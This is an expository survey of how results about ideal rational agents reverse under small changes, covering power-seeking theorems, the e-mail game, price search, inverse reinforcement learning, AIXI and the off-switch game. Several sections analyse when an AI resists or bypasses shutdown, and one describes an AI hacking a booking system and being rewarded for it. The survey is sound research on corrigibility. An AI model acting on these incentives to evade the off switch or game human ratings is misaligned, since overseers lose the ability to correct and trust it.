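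Developers do not choose rewards at random either. Suppose training fixes the reward for shutdown at c, while the other three rewards are still random numbers between 0 and 1. An optimal agent then stays on with probability 1 − c³. If developers reward an agent only for finishing tasks, c may be close to 0, and the agent almost always stays on. If they train it to value shutdown on request, c may be 0.9, and the agent stays on 27% of the time. The claim that the agent will probably stay on is false once c passes about 0.79.

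Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but say it may still be hard to specify ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. A trained system also may not adopt its reward as its goal, and Turner and Tadepalli only speculate that a different reward would produce a different goal. So even someone who knew which reward a company had used would have to test the trained system to learn how it ranks shutdown against other outcomes.

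## Reversals in models of rational people and markets

The power-seeking theorems depend on how goals are distributed among AI systems, which nobody can yet measure. Economists and game theorists, by contrast, can often take a model of perfectly rational people, relax one assumption by a known amount, and calculate the new result exactly. In several well-known models, even an arbitrarily small change reverses the result.

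### Two generals and an unreliable line

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Models of rational players usually assume that the players have common knowledge of the game. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) analyzes what can happen when players almost have common knowledge.

Game theorists often tell the story with two generals. Each can attack or hold, and a general who holds gets 0. If the enemy is weak and both attack, each gets 1. A general who attacks alone or attacks a strong enemy loses 2. If the generals have common knowledge that the enemy is weak, a joint attack is a stable plan, because neither would gain by holding while the other attacks.

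Now suppose that only Ames can see the enemy, which is weak with probability 0.49 (the figure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*). If the enemy is weak, Ames's computer sends a message to Burr's. Burr's computer automatically sends a confirmation, Ames's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability e of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost.

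If Burr has received nothing, the enemy is almost certainly strong, so he holds. Suppose Ames's computer has sent its message and had no reply. Either the message got lost, which has probability e, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which has probability (1 − e)e. Ames therefore puts the probability that Burr doesn't have the message at e/(e + (1 − e)e), or 1/(2 − e). If e is 0.01, this is 0.5025. Even if Burr attacks whenever he has the message, attacking is worth 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 to Ames, or about −0.51, so Ames holds too. Similarly, if Burr has one message and no reply to his confirmation, he thinks the confirmation probably got lost, in which case Ames is holding. The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations, so the generals never attack.

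With e at 0.01, the first ten messages all arrive about 90% of the time. Both generals then know that the enemy is weak, know that the other knows, and so on for several more layers, yet neither attacks. Reducing the loss rate to one message in a million would not help, since 1/(2 − e) would still be more than one half. The limit as e goes to zero is singular, because each general gets 0 for every positive e but can get 1 when e is exactly zero.

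According to *Faulty Communication*, the result holds with more realistic message timing and in some versions with more than two players. But it depends on the payoffs. If the payoff from a lone attack were −0.5 instead of −2, Ames could expect about 0.25 from attacking without a confirmation, and the chain of reasoning would not start.

The generals' failure to attack also depends on unlimited reasoning. Suppose the generals reason to a finite depth, like the players of matching pennies, and that a general of depth 0 attacks as soon as he knows the enemy is weak. Two generals of depth 4 then attack after each of their computers has sent three messages. With e at 0.01, that happens about 95% of the time when the enemy is weak. Generals who reason more deeply wait for more messages, and perfect reasoners never attack. The limit that the idealization removes helps these generals, as it helped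 Neyman's players when they couldn't count to 100.

### Almost common knowledge

The e-mail game looks close to common knowledge if we count how many layers of "he knows that I know" are true. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, instead measured closeness using common p-belief. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on. When p is 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

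By this measure, the generals are far from common knowledge. A general waiting for a confirmation always assigns a probability of slightly less than one half to the other having received his last message. The enemy's weakness is therefore never common p-belief for any p of one half or more, however reliable the line is.

Suppose instead that headquarters sees that the enemy is weak and broadcasts the news by radio, and that each general's radio fails independently with probability 0.01. A general who hears the broadcast is 99% sure that the other heard it too. When both hear it, the enemy's weakness is common 0.99-belief. A general who hears it expects a payoff of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 from attacking, so both attack if they hear it. If the enemy is weak, each general's expected payoff before the broadcast is about 0.96, and it rises smoothly to 1 as the radios become more reliable.

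Monderer and Samet proved this in general. If the players are very likely to have common p-belief in the game, with p close to 1, they can behave as they would under common knowledge, and none could gain more than a little by doing something else.

A slight change in the definition of approximate common knowledge can change whether people are able to coordinate. In *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited*, the game theorist Stephen Morris compared common p-belief with iterated p-belief. Iterated p-belief requires each person to give a probability of at least p to each statement in the chain separately ("you believe it", "you believe that I believe it"). Common p-belief requires each person to give that probability to the statements all being true together. The two conditions coincide when p is 1. But for any p below 1, Morris found events that are iterated p-belief almost all the time and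 yet never common r-belief, even for an r barely above one half. So two people could be 99.9% sure of every statement in the chain and still be unable to coordinate.

### A small cost of comparing prices

In the textbook model of a competitive market, two or more firms sell the same product, buyers know every price, and competition pushes the price down to the cost of production. In *A Model of Price Adjustment* (Diamond, 1971), buyers must pay a little to learn each price.

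Suppose the product costs £6 to make and is worth £10 to every buyer. A buyer sees one firm's price for free and pays 10p for each further quote. If every firm charged £6, any one of them could raise its price to £6.09 without losing a customer, because nobody pays 10p to save 9p. The same reasoning applies at every other price below £10. At £10, a firm has no reason to cut its price, because buyers at other firms would not find out. In the only stable outcome, every firm charges £10, the price a monopolist would choose.

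In Diamond's model, the price doesn't depend on the number of firms or the size of the search cost, as long as that cost is above zero. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Price Search* (2014), a set of lecture notes, describes the internet as a kind of laboratory for what happens when searching gets cheaper. In the model, cutting the cost of a quote from 10p to 1p leaves the price at £10, while making quotes free lowers it to £6.

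Diamond's model also idealizes buyers by assuming that they all face the same search cost. In later models, some buyers compare all prices for free. Each firm then wants to undercut its rivals for these buyers and overcharge the rest, so no fixed price is stable and firms vary their prices unpredictably. The table gives the average price for two firms.

| Buyers who compare prices for free | A quote costs the others 10p | A quote costs the others 1p | Quotes are free for all |
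|---|---|---|---|
| None | £10.00 | £10.00 | £6.00 |
| 1% | £9.96 | £6.99 | £6.00 |
| 20% | £6.43 | £6.04 | £6.00 |

If even 1% of buyers compare prices, the jump becomes a steep slope. When few buyers do, the average mark-up is roughly the search cost divided by the share who compare prices, up to the £4 ceiling. A search cost of 1p therefore has little effect if a fifth of buyers compare prices, but a large one if only one in a thousand does. The market's distance from the ideal depends on both the search cost and this share, just as the error for a falling body with drag depended on kt.

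### Mistakes that cost their makers almost nothing

In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued that a nearly rational firm that is slow to adjust its prices or wages may lose very little, and that the effect on the economy can still be much larger.

The reason is that profit changes little near its maximum. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both maximize profit, each produces 4 units and the price is 4. If both produce 1% too much, the price falls by 2%, but each firm earns only about 0.02% less than it would have with the best output given the other firm's. Halving the mistake halves the effect on the price but cuts the firm's loss to a quarter, so smaller mistakes are even harder for the firm to notice relative to their effect on the price.

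No reversal occurs here, since the price approaches 4 as the mistakes shrink. But it approaches slowly if we measure the mistakes by the profit the firms lose. Two firms that each earn 99% of the most they could, given what the other does, can push the price down by 13%. An agent that scores within 1% of the best possible result may therefore still affect others very differently than an ideal agent would. This matters more when many such agents err in the same direction, as copies of one AI system might.

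### Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, also relies on an ideal agent. It needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's goals produce her actions. The simplest is that she always acts optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes by making the probability of each action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is how much the action is worth to her, counting later rewards, and β is how reliably she picks the better action. If β is 2 and tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee, she picks tea over coffee 88% of the time.

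Real people are neither optimal nor Boltzmann-rational. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate a model of human behaviour must be for the goals inferred with it to be accurate. They measured the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and represented the person's goals as numerical parameters.

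Their pessimistic theorem covers choices from a continuous range, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as we like, for whom those actions are the most likely ones, but whose true goals are far from the inferred ones. The squared error is more than half the largest that the range of possible goals allows.

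In Hong and colleagues' example, a person chooses a point between 0 and 1, and she prefers one end or the other. She chooses 1, so a program that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that she prefers the high end. She actually prefers the low end, but she overrates a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she would land in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the model describes her almost perfectly. The inference is wrong only because her one observed choice was in that interval, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

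They also prove an optimistic theorem, which assumes that the model and the person are both strongly log-concave. Roughly, this means that as we increase the reward for one thing, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. The expected squared error in the inferred goals is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the person and the model, where c measures how sharply a person's actions distinguish one set of goals from another. Because the bound is on the squared error, cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the limit on the typical error.

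The assumption can fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares where going up is the best move if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not if it is in between.

The bound may also be too loose to use. For a short-sighted person, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence in terms of the discount factor, the number that multiplies a reward's weight at each step of delay. If there are five actions, rewards are at most 1, and the program assumes a discount factor of 0.98 when the person's is 0.97, the formula allows a divergence of about 167. At a divergence of 5, the model already gives the person's typical actions roughly 1/150 of their true probability.

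In their experiments, though, the inferred goal became more accurate in every case as the behavioural model did. They simulated short-sighted people, and people who underrated the role of chance, in three small grid worlds. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, and had a program infer the pad's location from their steering.

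### The same error under two measures

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked exactly which errors each behavioural model tolerates if the program has unlimited data. The optimality model tolerates none. If the inferred goals only have to imply the right best policy, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who sometimes tries every action and takes the best one most often. If the goals also have to rank all the worse policies correctly, it tolerates only a wrong value of β.

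None of the usual models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions affect the world. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two sets of goals on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies the same way. It shows that even a tiny error in the discount factor makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true goals. Skalse and Abate had earlier presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would still give similar goals.

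For example, suppose Ann can borrow 1,000 now in exchange for a repayment next year that would hurt her by 1,108. Her yearly discount factor is 0.91, so the loan is worth 1,000 − 0.91 × 1,108 to her, or about −8, and she tends to decline such loans. A program is given the correct value of the money to her now and estimates the harm of the repayment from her behaviour, but it uses a discount factor of 0.92, so its estimate is only 1,096. If another program then manages her money using that estimate and the correct discount factor, it values the loan at about +3 and accepts it. The small error reverses the decision because the loan's gain and loss are large and nearly cancel. With a loan of 1,000,000, an error of 0.00001 in the discount factor is enough to cause a mistake of the same size.

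Hong and colleagues found a linear bound for the same kind of error, partly because their reward functions were simpler. In the grid worlds, the program had to infer only how much one goal square was worth, so there were no large sums that could cancel. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, though they note that restricting the allowed functions may remove some of their negative results.

They also measure the distance between goals differently. Suppose Ann picks tea over coffee 50.1% of the time and Bob picks it 49.9% of the time. With β at 1, tea is worth 0.004 more than coffee to Ann and 0.004 less to Bob. Hong and colleagues would count these goals as almost identical because they compare the values, while Skalse and Abate would put them as far apart as possible because they compare the rankings. Largely because of cases like this, Skalse and Abate could prove that no behavioural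 model in which actions vary continuously with goals is safe against small errors in the observed behaviour.

The ranking measure can exaggerate small errors. Someone who confuses Ann's taste with Bob's gives her a drink she likes only 0.004 less, but the ranking measure counts this as a severe error. The numerical measure can understate errors that matter, as in the loan example, where an error of about 1% in how much the repayment hurts makes the program accept a loan that Ann would decline. We usually want to know how much Ann would lose if a system acted on the inferred goals, which depends on the choices the system will make for her. A claim that a behavioural model is nearly right therefore means little until we know how the error was measured and how the model will be used.

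### Can a better model of people solve the problem?

Researchers have tried to make the behavioural model more realistic. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that a program could sometimes infer goals better from an irrational person than from a rational one, if it knew which kind of irrationality the person had. It inferred goals much less accurately when it wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward because she cannot see a larger one further off. A program that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much to her as the larger one.

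Learning the behavioural model from the same data as the goals runs into an obstacle that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes their result. If a program looks for the simplest combination of goals and behavioural model, some combinations that fit the data perfectly will be useless. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose, and we can't tell which from the games alone.

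Developers of language models usually collect people's ratings of a system's answers, infer a reward function from the ratings, and train the system on it. This too needs an assumption about how ratings reflect what people want. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk she gave after joining Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) imagines asking an AI to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with hers. She sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up, but she would not have done so if she had known how the AI got it.

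Dragan recommends that systems remain uncertain about the reward function instead of settling on one best guess. She thinks this would help when the data leave a question open, such as whether a large amount of something is good when people have rated only small amounts. But it doesn't help when the ratings are consistently biased, because more data then makes the system more confident in the wrong answer. Hong and colleagues thought their worst case unlikely because the person's error had to fall exactly on the observed actions. Training on ratings makes that more likely, because it steers a system towards the answers that people overrate.

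## AIXI: dependence on its prior and on standing outside its world

The universal agent AIXI has unlimited computing power, but with some priors it can stay wrong however much data it gets, just as a system trained on biased ratings can.

At each step k, AIXI takes an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. If m is the last step, it chooses its action at step t by the rule

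aₜ = argmax{aₜ} Σ{eₜ} … max{aₘ} Σ{eₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The sum rₜ + … + rₘ is the reward still to come in one possible future, and ξ is the weight of that future. Each Σ sums over the percepts the world might return, and each max picks the best action at a later step. The argmax gives the first action of the best plan. Earlier actions and percepts stay fixed at what happened.

The weight comes from the universal prior:

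ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ{p} 2^(−ℓ(p))

Here p ranges over the programs that print e₁…eₘ when they run on U, a universal computer (one that can run any program), and receive the actions a₁…aₘ one at a time. The length of p in bits is ℓ(p). Each program is a hypothesis about the world, and a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) treats AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's prior. Other agents do better in particular environments, and the weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, U.

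### Predicting with the wrong prior, and acting on it

Suppose a program uses these weights only to predict a sequence of bits, always choosing the bit that the surviving hypotheses favour. Each error eliminates at least half of the surviving weight. The true hypothesis is never eliminated, so if its weight is w, the predictor makes at most log₂(1/w) errors. For a 30-bit program, the limit is 30 errors, however long the sequence. If we switch to another universal computer, on which the same program needs a 100-bit translator, the limit rises to 130. The choice of U therefore changes the limit only by a fixed number of errors, and people who work on prediction can mostly ignore it.

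This argument works because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only what follows from the action it took. In the earlier example, slot machine A is worth 8 or 2 a play, depending on its make, and gamble B is worth 5.6. An agent that expects very many plays should test A, since it will then average about 6.8 a play. But if the agent also gives a weight of 0.2 to the hypothesis that playing A even once stops all payouts forever, testing A is worth only 0.8 × 6.8, or 5.44. The agent then plays B forever and never finds out whether the threat was real. If A is the better make and there is no threat, the agent earns 2.4 less on every play than it could have. The agent stops testing A once the weight of the threat passes about 0.18. The same change would lead a predictor to make at most one extra error, because every other hypothesis keeps 80% of its weight.

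In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a suitable prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy, however foolish, as long as AIXI expects more than a small positive reward ε from doing so. They define an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments until the agent departs from the policy, then gives zero reward forever. Their "dogmatic prior" gives this environment 1/ε times the weight of the ordinary mixture. If the highest possible reward is 1, AIXI then expects less than ε from any departure, so it keeps to the policy. Evidence cannot change this, because both hypotheses predict the same percepts while the agent follows the policy. With ε at 0.01, the prior is skewed by a factor of 100, which would cause a predictor to make at most seven more errors.

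In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the dogma could be a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI would then average 1/3 per bit, while tossing a coin would average 1/2. AIXI would still learn the right answers, because it learns to predict its own rewards. The dogma's threat fails only if the agent cares only about the next reward.

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural computer, so a defender of AIXI has no agreed rule for excluding U as too peculiar to choose, even though Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural. We could require that the chosen computer and some reference computer each need only a short translator to run the other's programs. This would exclude computers that build in elaborate dogmas, because their translators must include the policy, but perhaps not one that builds in "always do nothing". We would still have to choose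 the reference computer.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI's policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If two policies ever choose differently, then for each of them some computable environment leads up to that choice and afterwards gives that policy the maximum reward forever and the other none. Neither policy can therefore do at least as well as the other in every environment, so even an agent that never does anything is Pareto optimal. Pareto optimality does rule out some predictors, however. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that, for some measures of error, any predictor that differs from the mixture must do worse than it on at least one possible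 source.

The usual measure of an agent's intelligence, its expected reward over all computable environments, has the same weakness as AIXI because it uses the same weights. AIXI gets the top score if the same reference computer, U, defines both the agent and the measure. Leike and Hutter showed that if the computers differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and that for some choice of U, doing nothing scores almost the maximum. Genewein and colleagues' upper limit holds for any fixed U but does not determine which U to use, and they acknowledge that the choice may matter in practice.

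### Making the agent explore

The natural fix is to make the agent explore. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. In the slot-machine example, it has a 0.4 probability of drawing the hypothesis that A is the better make and there is no threat. If it draws that hypothesis, it plays A, and a single play disproves the threat if it is empty.

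Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that if an agent using Thompson sampling has a prior that gives the true environment some weight, the expected gap between its future reward and the most it could earn from then on shrinks to zero. They could not say how fast, and they think a general rate is probably impossible for so large a class of environments.

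Judging the agent only on its payouts "from now on" is a serious limitation. If the threat about A is real, the same draw ends all payouts, and the agent then counts as optimal because every action is equally worthless. Regret counts losses from the start, and it grows more slowly than time only if the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes.

Thompson sampling can also explore far too much. Suppose one lever always pays 0.99, one of 1,000 others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 plays, the best policy given this information is to pull the first lever every time, which earns 10 less than always pulling the lever that pays 1. Thompson sampling tries the other levers until it finds the one that pays 1, and loses about 500.

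Stronger guarantees require more exploration. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. This agent is certain to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment, provided it looks only a limited distance ahead. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, because any agent with such a guarantee must keep trying everything, every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about.

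No exploration rule can avoid this choice. Suppose one of two doors leads to ruin, and only opening a door reveals which. A policy that does well when the left door is fatal does badly when the right one is. Any agent that avoids ruin does so because of its prior or information from somewhere else, such as records of what happened to others. Genewein and colleagues suggest training on as much varied data as possible, but note that watching others is sometimes not enough to learn how to act.

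### An agent that cannot be damaged

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. This follows from AIXI's formula, in which every hypothesis is a program that takes actions as input and none describes how the agent produces them.

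According to *Anvil Problem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its head "just to see what happens", because it cannot represent the possibility that an outside event could change its computation. He said the same of AIXItl, a computable version that considers only programs up to length l and running time t.

The conclusion is stronger than the formula supports. "After the anvil falls, the reward is zero for ever" is a computable hypothesis, and AIXI would avoid the anvil if it gave that hypothesis enough weight. But AIXI cannot represent damage that leaves it running and changes how it chooses, because its calculation of the future assumes that it will take the maximizing action at every later step. *The Problem with AIXI* considers attaching a scanner that reports the state of the machine's own transistors. The agent would receive these readings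 only as more percepts, and the paper argues that even accurate knowledge of its hardware would not make such an agent recognize that it could be badly damaged.

In one proposed fix, the agent ignores its record of past actions and recomputes what it would have chosen. If engineers tamper slightly with the machine, the agent can then observe that its actual actions sometimes differ from the ones it computes. It can learn how physical interference causes the difference and infer that dropping an anvil on the machine would make the difference permanent. This seems promising, but it relies on the engineers' experiments and on the agent computing its ideal choices exactly, which no real machine can do.

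The boundary between AIXI and its environment is hard to relax gradually. If e is the chance, at each step, that the world alters the agent's hardware, then e is not a fixed property of the surroundings, because the agent's own actions change it, as when a robot walks into a river. Even when e is zero, the boundary is incomplete, because the hardware still uses power, gives off heat, and runs code that others may read.

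AIXI is also incomputable, while all its hypotheses are computable, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. The computable version, AIXItl, has the same problem. It considers only programs that run within time t, and simulating a world that contains AIXItl takes longer than that. Increasing t lets AIXItl consider slower programs, but it also lengthens the time needed to simulate that world by at least as much.

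### Putting the agent inside

The most direct remedy is to let the programs explain the actions as well as the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that it fails, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail before Wyeth and Hutter. They considered one of the simplest possible worlds, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule, but they showed that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's confidence in the rule never converges to certainty.

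The result is a worst case. The actions in that sequence follow no computable pattern, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose them. The failure also disappears if we rescale the probabilities of the next symbol to add up to one. They otherwise add up to less than one because some programs stop printing. After rescaling, the agent learns every deterministic world, whatever the actions. Whether it also learns worlds that involve chance is an open question.

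A more thorough approach uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. An agent with this oracle can consider hypotheses in which the world contains agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because there is an algorithm whose answers approach the oracle's over time. But they consider it seriously limited because it still describes an agent with unlimited computing power.

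*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on these oracles. Its agents have a prior over whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself, so they predict their own actions as well as the rest of the universe. An agent's own action is then evidence about what similar agents will do. In a single round of Neyman's prisoner's dilemma, suppose an agent thinks the other will make the same choice as it does with probability q. Its expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and q + 4(1 − q) from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 2/3. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other's always defects, even against an exact copy of itself.

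Moving the boundary therefore reverses a standard conclusion about ideal agents, but only if an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what others will do. Evidential decision theorists accept this, but causal decision theorists reject it because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that treating choices as evidence is rational for agents that are part of their world. They also prove that the universal prior favours universes containing similar agents, since one program can describe two such agents more briefly than two separate programs can.

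None of this removes the dependence on the prior. Leike and Hutter's argument applies to any Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include worlds that react to its actions, if we can choose the prior's weights freely.

### What a computable version inherits

For any U, some computable agent scores almost as well as AIXI. One such agent follows a table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps and then repeats one fixed action forever. It still scores well because rewards far in the future count for very little. Nobody could compile the table, but its existence shows that an agent can get a nearly ideal score regardless of what it does later on.

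*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) describes a version of AIXI that can run on a computer. It predicts each bit of the next percept from at most the last D bits of history, using decision trees as its hypotheses. When D is 6, there are about 210 billion possible trees, but the program can average over all of them with a short calculation at each of at most 127 nodes. The tree that ignores the past gets a prior weight of 1/2, and the largest tree gets 2⁻⁶³. The program therefore keeps AIXI's preference for simple hypotheses but loses its generality. It also keeps AIXI's boundary between agent and environment, since its trees take the agent's actions as given.

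An approximation can also fail in ways the ideal does not. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI, from taking any action.

Language models resemble AIXI more loosely. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet text approximates universal prediction, and that adding planning would bring it closer to AIXI. During this training, the model sees the actual next word whatever it guessed, so like any pure predictor it can learn from each wrong guess. Once it acts as an agent, it sees only the results of the actions it takes. Its training data and later fine-tuning shape its initial beliefs, as the choice of U does for AIXI, and they can leave it with a false belief that it never tests.

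The boundary between agent and environment is less of a problem for language-model agents. Meulemans and colleagues point out that these agents predict their own actions and percepts together, as the embedded agents they describe do. The training text also includes many accounts of computers that break, lose power or run altered software, so a language-model agent can represent damage to its own hardware. Only tests of the particular system can show whether it takes such damage into account when it acts.

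## The off-switch game under weaker assumptions

An AI agent that can represent damage to its own hardware can also represent someone switching it off, and the power-seeking theorems suggest that many goals would give it a reason to prevent this. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that an agent that is unsure what people want would leave its off switch alone if the human always decides correctly. Other researchers have since relaxed this and other assumptions.

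### Why an uncertain robot lets a human decide

A robot can take one action, such as booking a hotel room for someone. The action is worth U to her, and U may be negative. She knows U and the robot doesn't, but the robot's only aim is to get her as much value as possible. It can act without asking her, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

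A rational human allows the action only if U is not negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. This is never less than either one, and the same holds when averaging over everything the robot considers possible, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least max(E[U], 0). Waiting is therefore never worse than the better of the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

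Suppose the robot thinks U is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 2. Acting is worth 0.5 on average. If the robot waits, the human allows the action two thirds of the time, when it is worth 1 on average, so waiting is worth 0.667. The difference of 0.167 is the harm her veto prevents. The action is harmful a third of the time, and does 0.5 of harm on average in those cases.

The argument works only if the human's veto depends on U. If she pressed the off switch at random, regardless of U, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], which is never more than the better of acting (worth E[U]) and switching off (worth 0).

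### When the human makes mistakes

If the human decides wrongly with probability q, whatever U is, waiting is worth 0.667(1 − q) − 0.167q, or 0.667 − 0.833q. The advantage of waiting shrinks steadily as q rises, and above q = 0.2 the robot does better by acting without her.

Now suppose the robot knows that U is 1. Acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1 − q. The two are equal if the human is perfect, but if q is above zero, the robot does better by acting without waiting for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of U has a reason to bypass the human unless she is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

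The gradual loss and the immediate reversal come from one formula. Let G be the action's expected gain, counting harmful cases as zero, and L its expected harm, counting good cases as zero. If G is larger than L, the robot waits as long as the human's error rate q is below L/(G + L). If the robot believes U lies between −x and 2, this limit is x²/(4 + x²), which is 20% when x is 1, 0.25% when x is 0.1, and zero when x is zero. A human who errs once in a hundred decisions is therefore close enough to ideal for the robot to wait when x is 1, but not when x is 0.1.

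Mistakes do less damage if they happen mostly when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with the Boltzmann-rational person used in research on inferring goals, who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). With U between −1 and 2, the robot waits for her decision unless β is below about 1.25, the value at which she is wrong 28% of the time.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of mistakes. It shows that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when it is good and when it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. This result implies that the kind of mistake matters a great deal. If the human never allows a harmful action but sometimes blocks a good one,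 the robot with U between −1 and 2 stops waiting once she blocks more than 25% of the good ones. If she allows every good action and 99% of the harmful ones, the robot still waits, so a robot's willingness to wait is poor evidence that human oversight is working.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a robot that uses a machine-learning model to estimate a human's utilities from her messages. The paper proves that the robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational, and that if she is not, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities. The paper also warns against building AI systems on models that ignore their own uncertainty.

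### A robot with the wrong model

Because the robot's beliefs have been accurate so far, it has bypassed the human only when this was better for her on average. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers what happens if programmers make an error. In his example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the robot believes that the action is worth either 2 or 54. The action then looks better than the alternative in both cases, so nothing the human says can change the robot's choice. She loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. The other cases can't make up for this because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value for her whatever she does. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the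 faulty robot ignores it.

Smaller errors weaken deference more gradually. If U really lies between −1 and 2 but the robot overestimates it by 0.1, the robot tolerates a human error rate of up to 15.5% instead of 20%. The limit falls to 3.8% if the overestimate is 0.5, and to zero if it is 1, because the robot then thinks the action can't do harm.

This is a more serious problem than human error because people most need an off switch when a robot is confidently wrong, which is also when the robot has no reason to let them use it.

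Carey also tries some repairs. If engineers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can secure an expected value of 0.9 in his example, but the robot may then avoid any situation in which she could give the order. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot useless because it shuts down every time. Compensating the robot exactly for what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the switch leaves it even slightly better off. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module whose code engineers can verify and which works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, and Carey leaves open how to ensure this.

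### When the AI knows something the human does not

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the human perfectly rational but lets each side know things the other doesn't. In one example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows which of two operating system versions she has. The assistant's code works properly on only one version, and the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth to her.

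| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

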